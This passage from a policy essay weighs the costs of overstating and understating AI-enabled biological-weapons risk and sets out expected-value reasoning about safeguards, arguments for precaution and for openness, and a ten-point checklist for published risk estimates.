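These clauses also affect what other companies do. If five companies each promise to relax their safeguards when one of the others does, a single careless release could remove the safeguards at all five. Each company would correctly calculate that its own safeguards had lost most of their value, although keeping the other four companies' safeguards might have prevented a lot of harm. A government can prevent this by setting a minimum for every company, as the DNA suppliers have asked it to do in their industry.

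### The cost of overstating a threat

Exaggerating a threat can waste money. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States built a large biodefence programme aimed mainly at terrorists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast Hear This Idea that much of the money was wasted, because terrorists were not able to make biological weapons, and that the programme drew attention away from natural outbreaks, which she considers much more likely.

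Her conclusion is stronger for some kinds of spending than for others. A detector that finds only one weapon is wasted if nobody uses that weapon. Vaccine research and better-prepared hospitals also help against natural diseases, and Gronvall recommends more spending on both for that reason. An official who doubts an estimate can favour measures that would be worth having even if the estimate is far too high.

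Restrictions can also harm research. Scientists whose work could be misused also look for treatments, and a restriction usually affects far more of them than attackers. Hindustan Times describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram. A rule that kept capable models out of laboratories would prevent such savings as well as any misuse. Lost benefits are easy to leave out of a calculation because nobody can identify the patients that an undeveloped drug would have cured.

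Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks people also believe false stories about biological weapons partly because they have heard for decades that these weapons are easy to make. Russia has spread stories that American-funded laboratories in neighbouring countries make biological weapons, including one aimed only at ethnic Russians. Russian scientists publicly called that weapon impossible.

### The cost of understating it

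Even a small attack can be expensive. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing a biological agent in the United States. Hindustan Times reports that 22 people fell ill and five died, 32,000 took preventive antibiotics, and cleaning the postal buildings cost more than $200 million. At GovAI's value per death, the five deaths amount to about $42 million, so an estimate that counted only deaths would have missed most of the cost.

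The official can compare the two kinds of error if he or she knows the cost of the safeguard. Suppose it costs $1 billion a year and is worth $10 billion if the threat is real, but nothing if it isn't. Wrongly dismissing the threat then loses $9 billion a year, and wrongly believing in it loses $1 billion. The safeguard is worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real is more than 10%, which is the cost divided by the benefit. If the safeguard cost $5 billion, the chance would have to be more than 50%. Someone who thinks a threat is probably exaggerated can therefore still support a cheap safeguard against it.

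This reasoning can also justify too much spending. There are many conceivable threats, and a government that spent $1 billion on every threat with a small chance of being real would soon run out of money for hospitals. It has to compare safeguards with one another, as well as with doing nothing.

### Precaution and openness

The case for precaution is that some mistakes can't be undone. A company can loosen a filter later if it proves unnecessary, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and nobody can undo an epidemic. Evidence also arrives late, often after companies have released newer models. Most of the people an epidemic would harm don't profit from the model, so a company left to itself will probably spend too little on safety.

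One argument for openness is that many people use these tools for good purposes. Scientists in poorer institutions may depend on models they can download and adapt. Outside researchers can examine such models for faults, and defenders can use them to develop treatments and better screening. Restrictions can also leave a powerful technology in the hands of a few companies and governments. Lu and Lewis argue that the phrase "dual-use" itself leads policymakers to think mainly about preventing harm. They want governments to pay for valuable work that the market neglects, such as new antibiotics and treatments for very rare diseases, and to provide shared tests so that small developers don't each have to invent their own.

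Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is also wary of regulating before collecting evidence. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she recommends that research bodies watch scientists use AI in real experiments, record where it helps and where it fails, and base any rules on what they find. These observations would provide evidence that written tests can't. However, they would take time and would show what AI does for legitimate scientists with colleagues and equipment, who are not the people the rules are meant to stop.

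The disagreement is partly about what to do while the evidence is being collected. In the earlier example, a safeguard was equally likely to be worth $10 billion or $2 billion a year, an average of $6 billion. If it costs $5 billion a year, adopting it now gains $1 billion on average in the first year, so it is better to adopt it and drop it if a study finds the lower value. If it costs $7 billion a year, the first year would lose $1 billion on average, so it is better to wait for the study. This assumes that a government will drop a safeguard that proves unnecessary. People who doubt that have a good reason to ask for more evidence before the safeguard is adopted, though an expiry date in the rule would partly address their concern.

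An open release can't be taken back, which is a reason to consider delaying it. During a delay of a few months, users go without the technology's benefits. The delay is worthwhile if the tests done in that time have a good enough chance of finding a serious problem. A company with no tests planned has no such reason to wait.

### What a published estimate should state

Officials can use an estimate in these ways only if its authors publish enough detail. They should state:

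1. who the actor is, which stage the estimate covers, and what counts as success;
2. which version of the tool they assessed, on what date, and whether its safeguards were on;
3. what the comparison group could use, including other AI tools, and the date of that baseline;
4. the chance of success both with and without the tool, as well as any ratio between them;
5. the range for each figure, and whether the central value is a median or an average;
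6. which figures come from measurements, which from experts and which from the authors' own guesses;
7. what they assumed about the number of people who try, repeated attempts, other routes and the defences in place;
8. who paid for the work, who checked it, and whether the authors fixed the main outcome in advance;
9. how large an error would change the decision the estimate is meant to inform;
10. what event or date should lead someone to repeat it.

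Companies may have to keep some details of dangerous tasks private. They can still publish nearly everything on this list and show the rest to a government institute or independent reviewer, who can report whether it supports the conclusion.

A short statement about the map application might read: "In June 2026 we asked 20 people with no experience of burglary to find a rented cottage within two hours. Two of the ten who used road signs and a paper map succeeded, compared with nine of the ten who used the application, a gain of 70 percentage points (95% range 27 to 86). We didn't test getting in, carrying the goods or selling them. The application's maker paid for the study. The test should be repeated when the application changes or when most people have a similar one."
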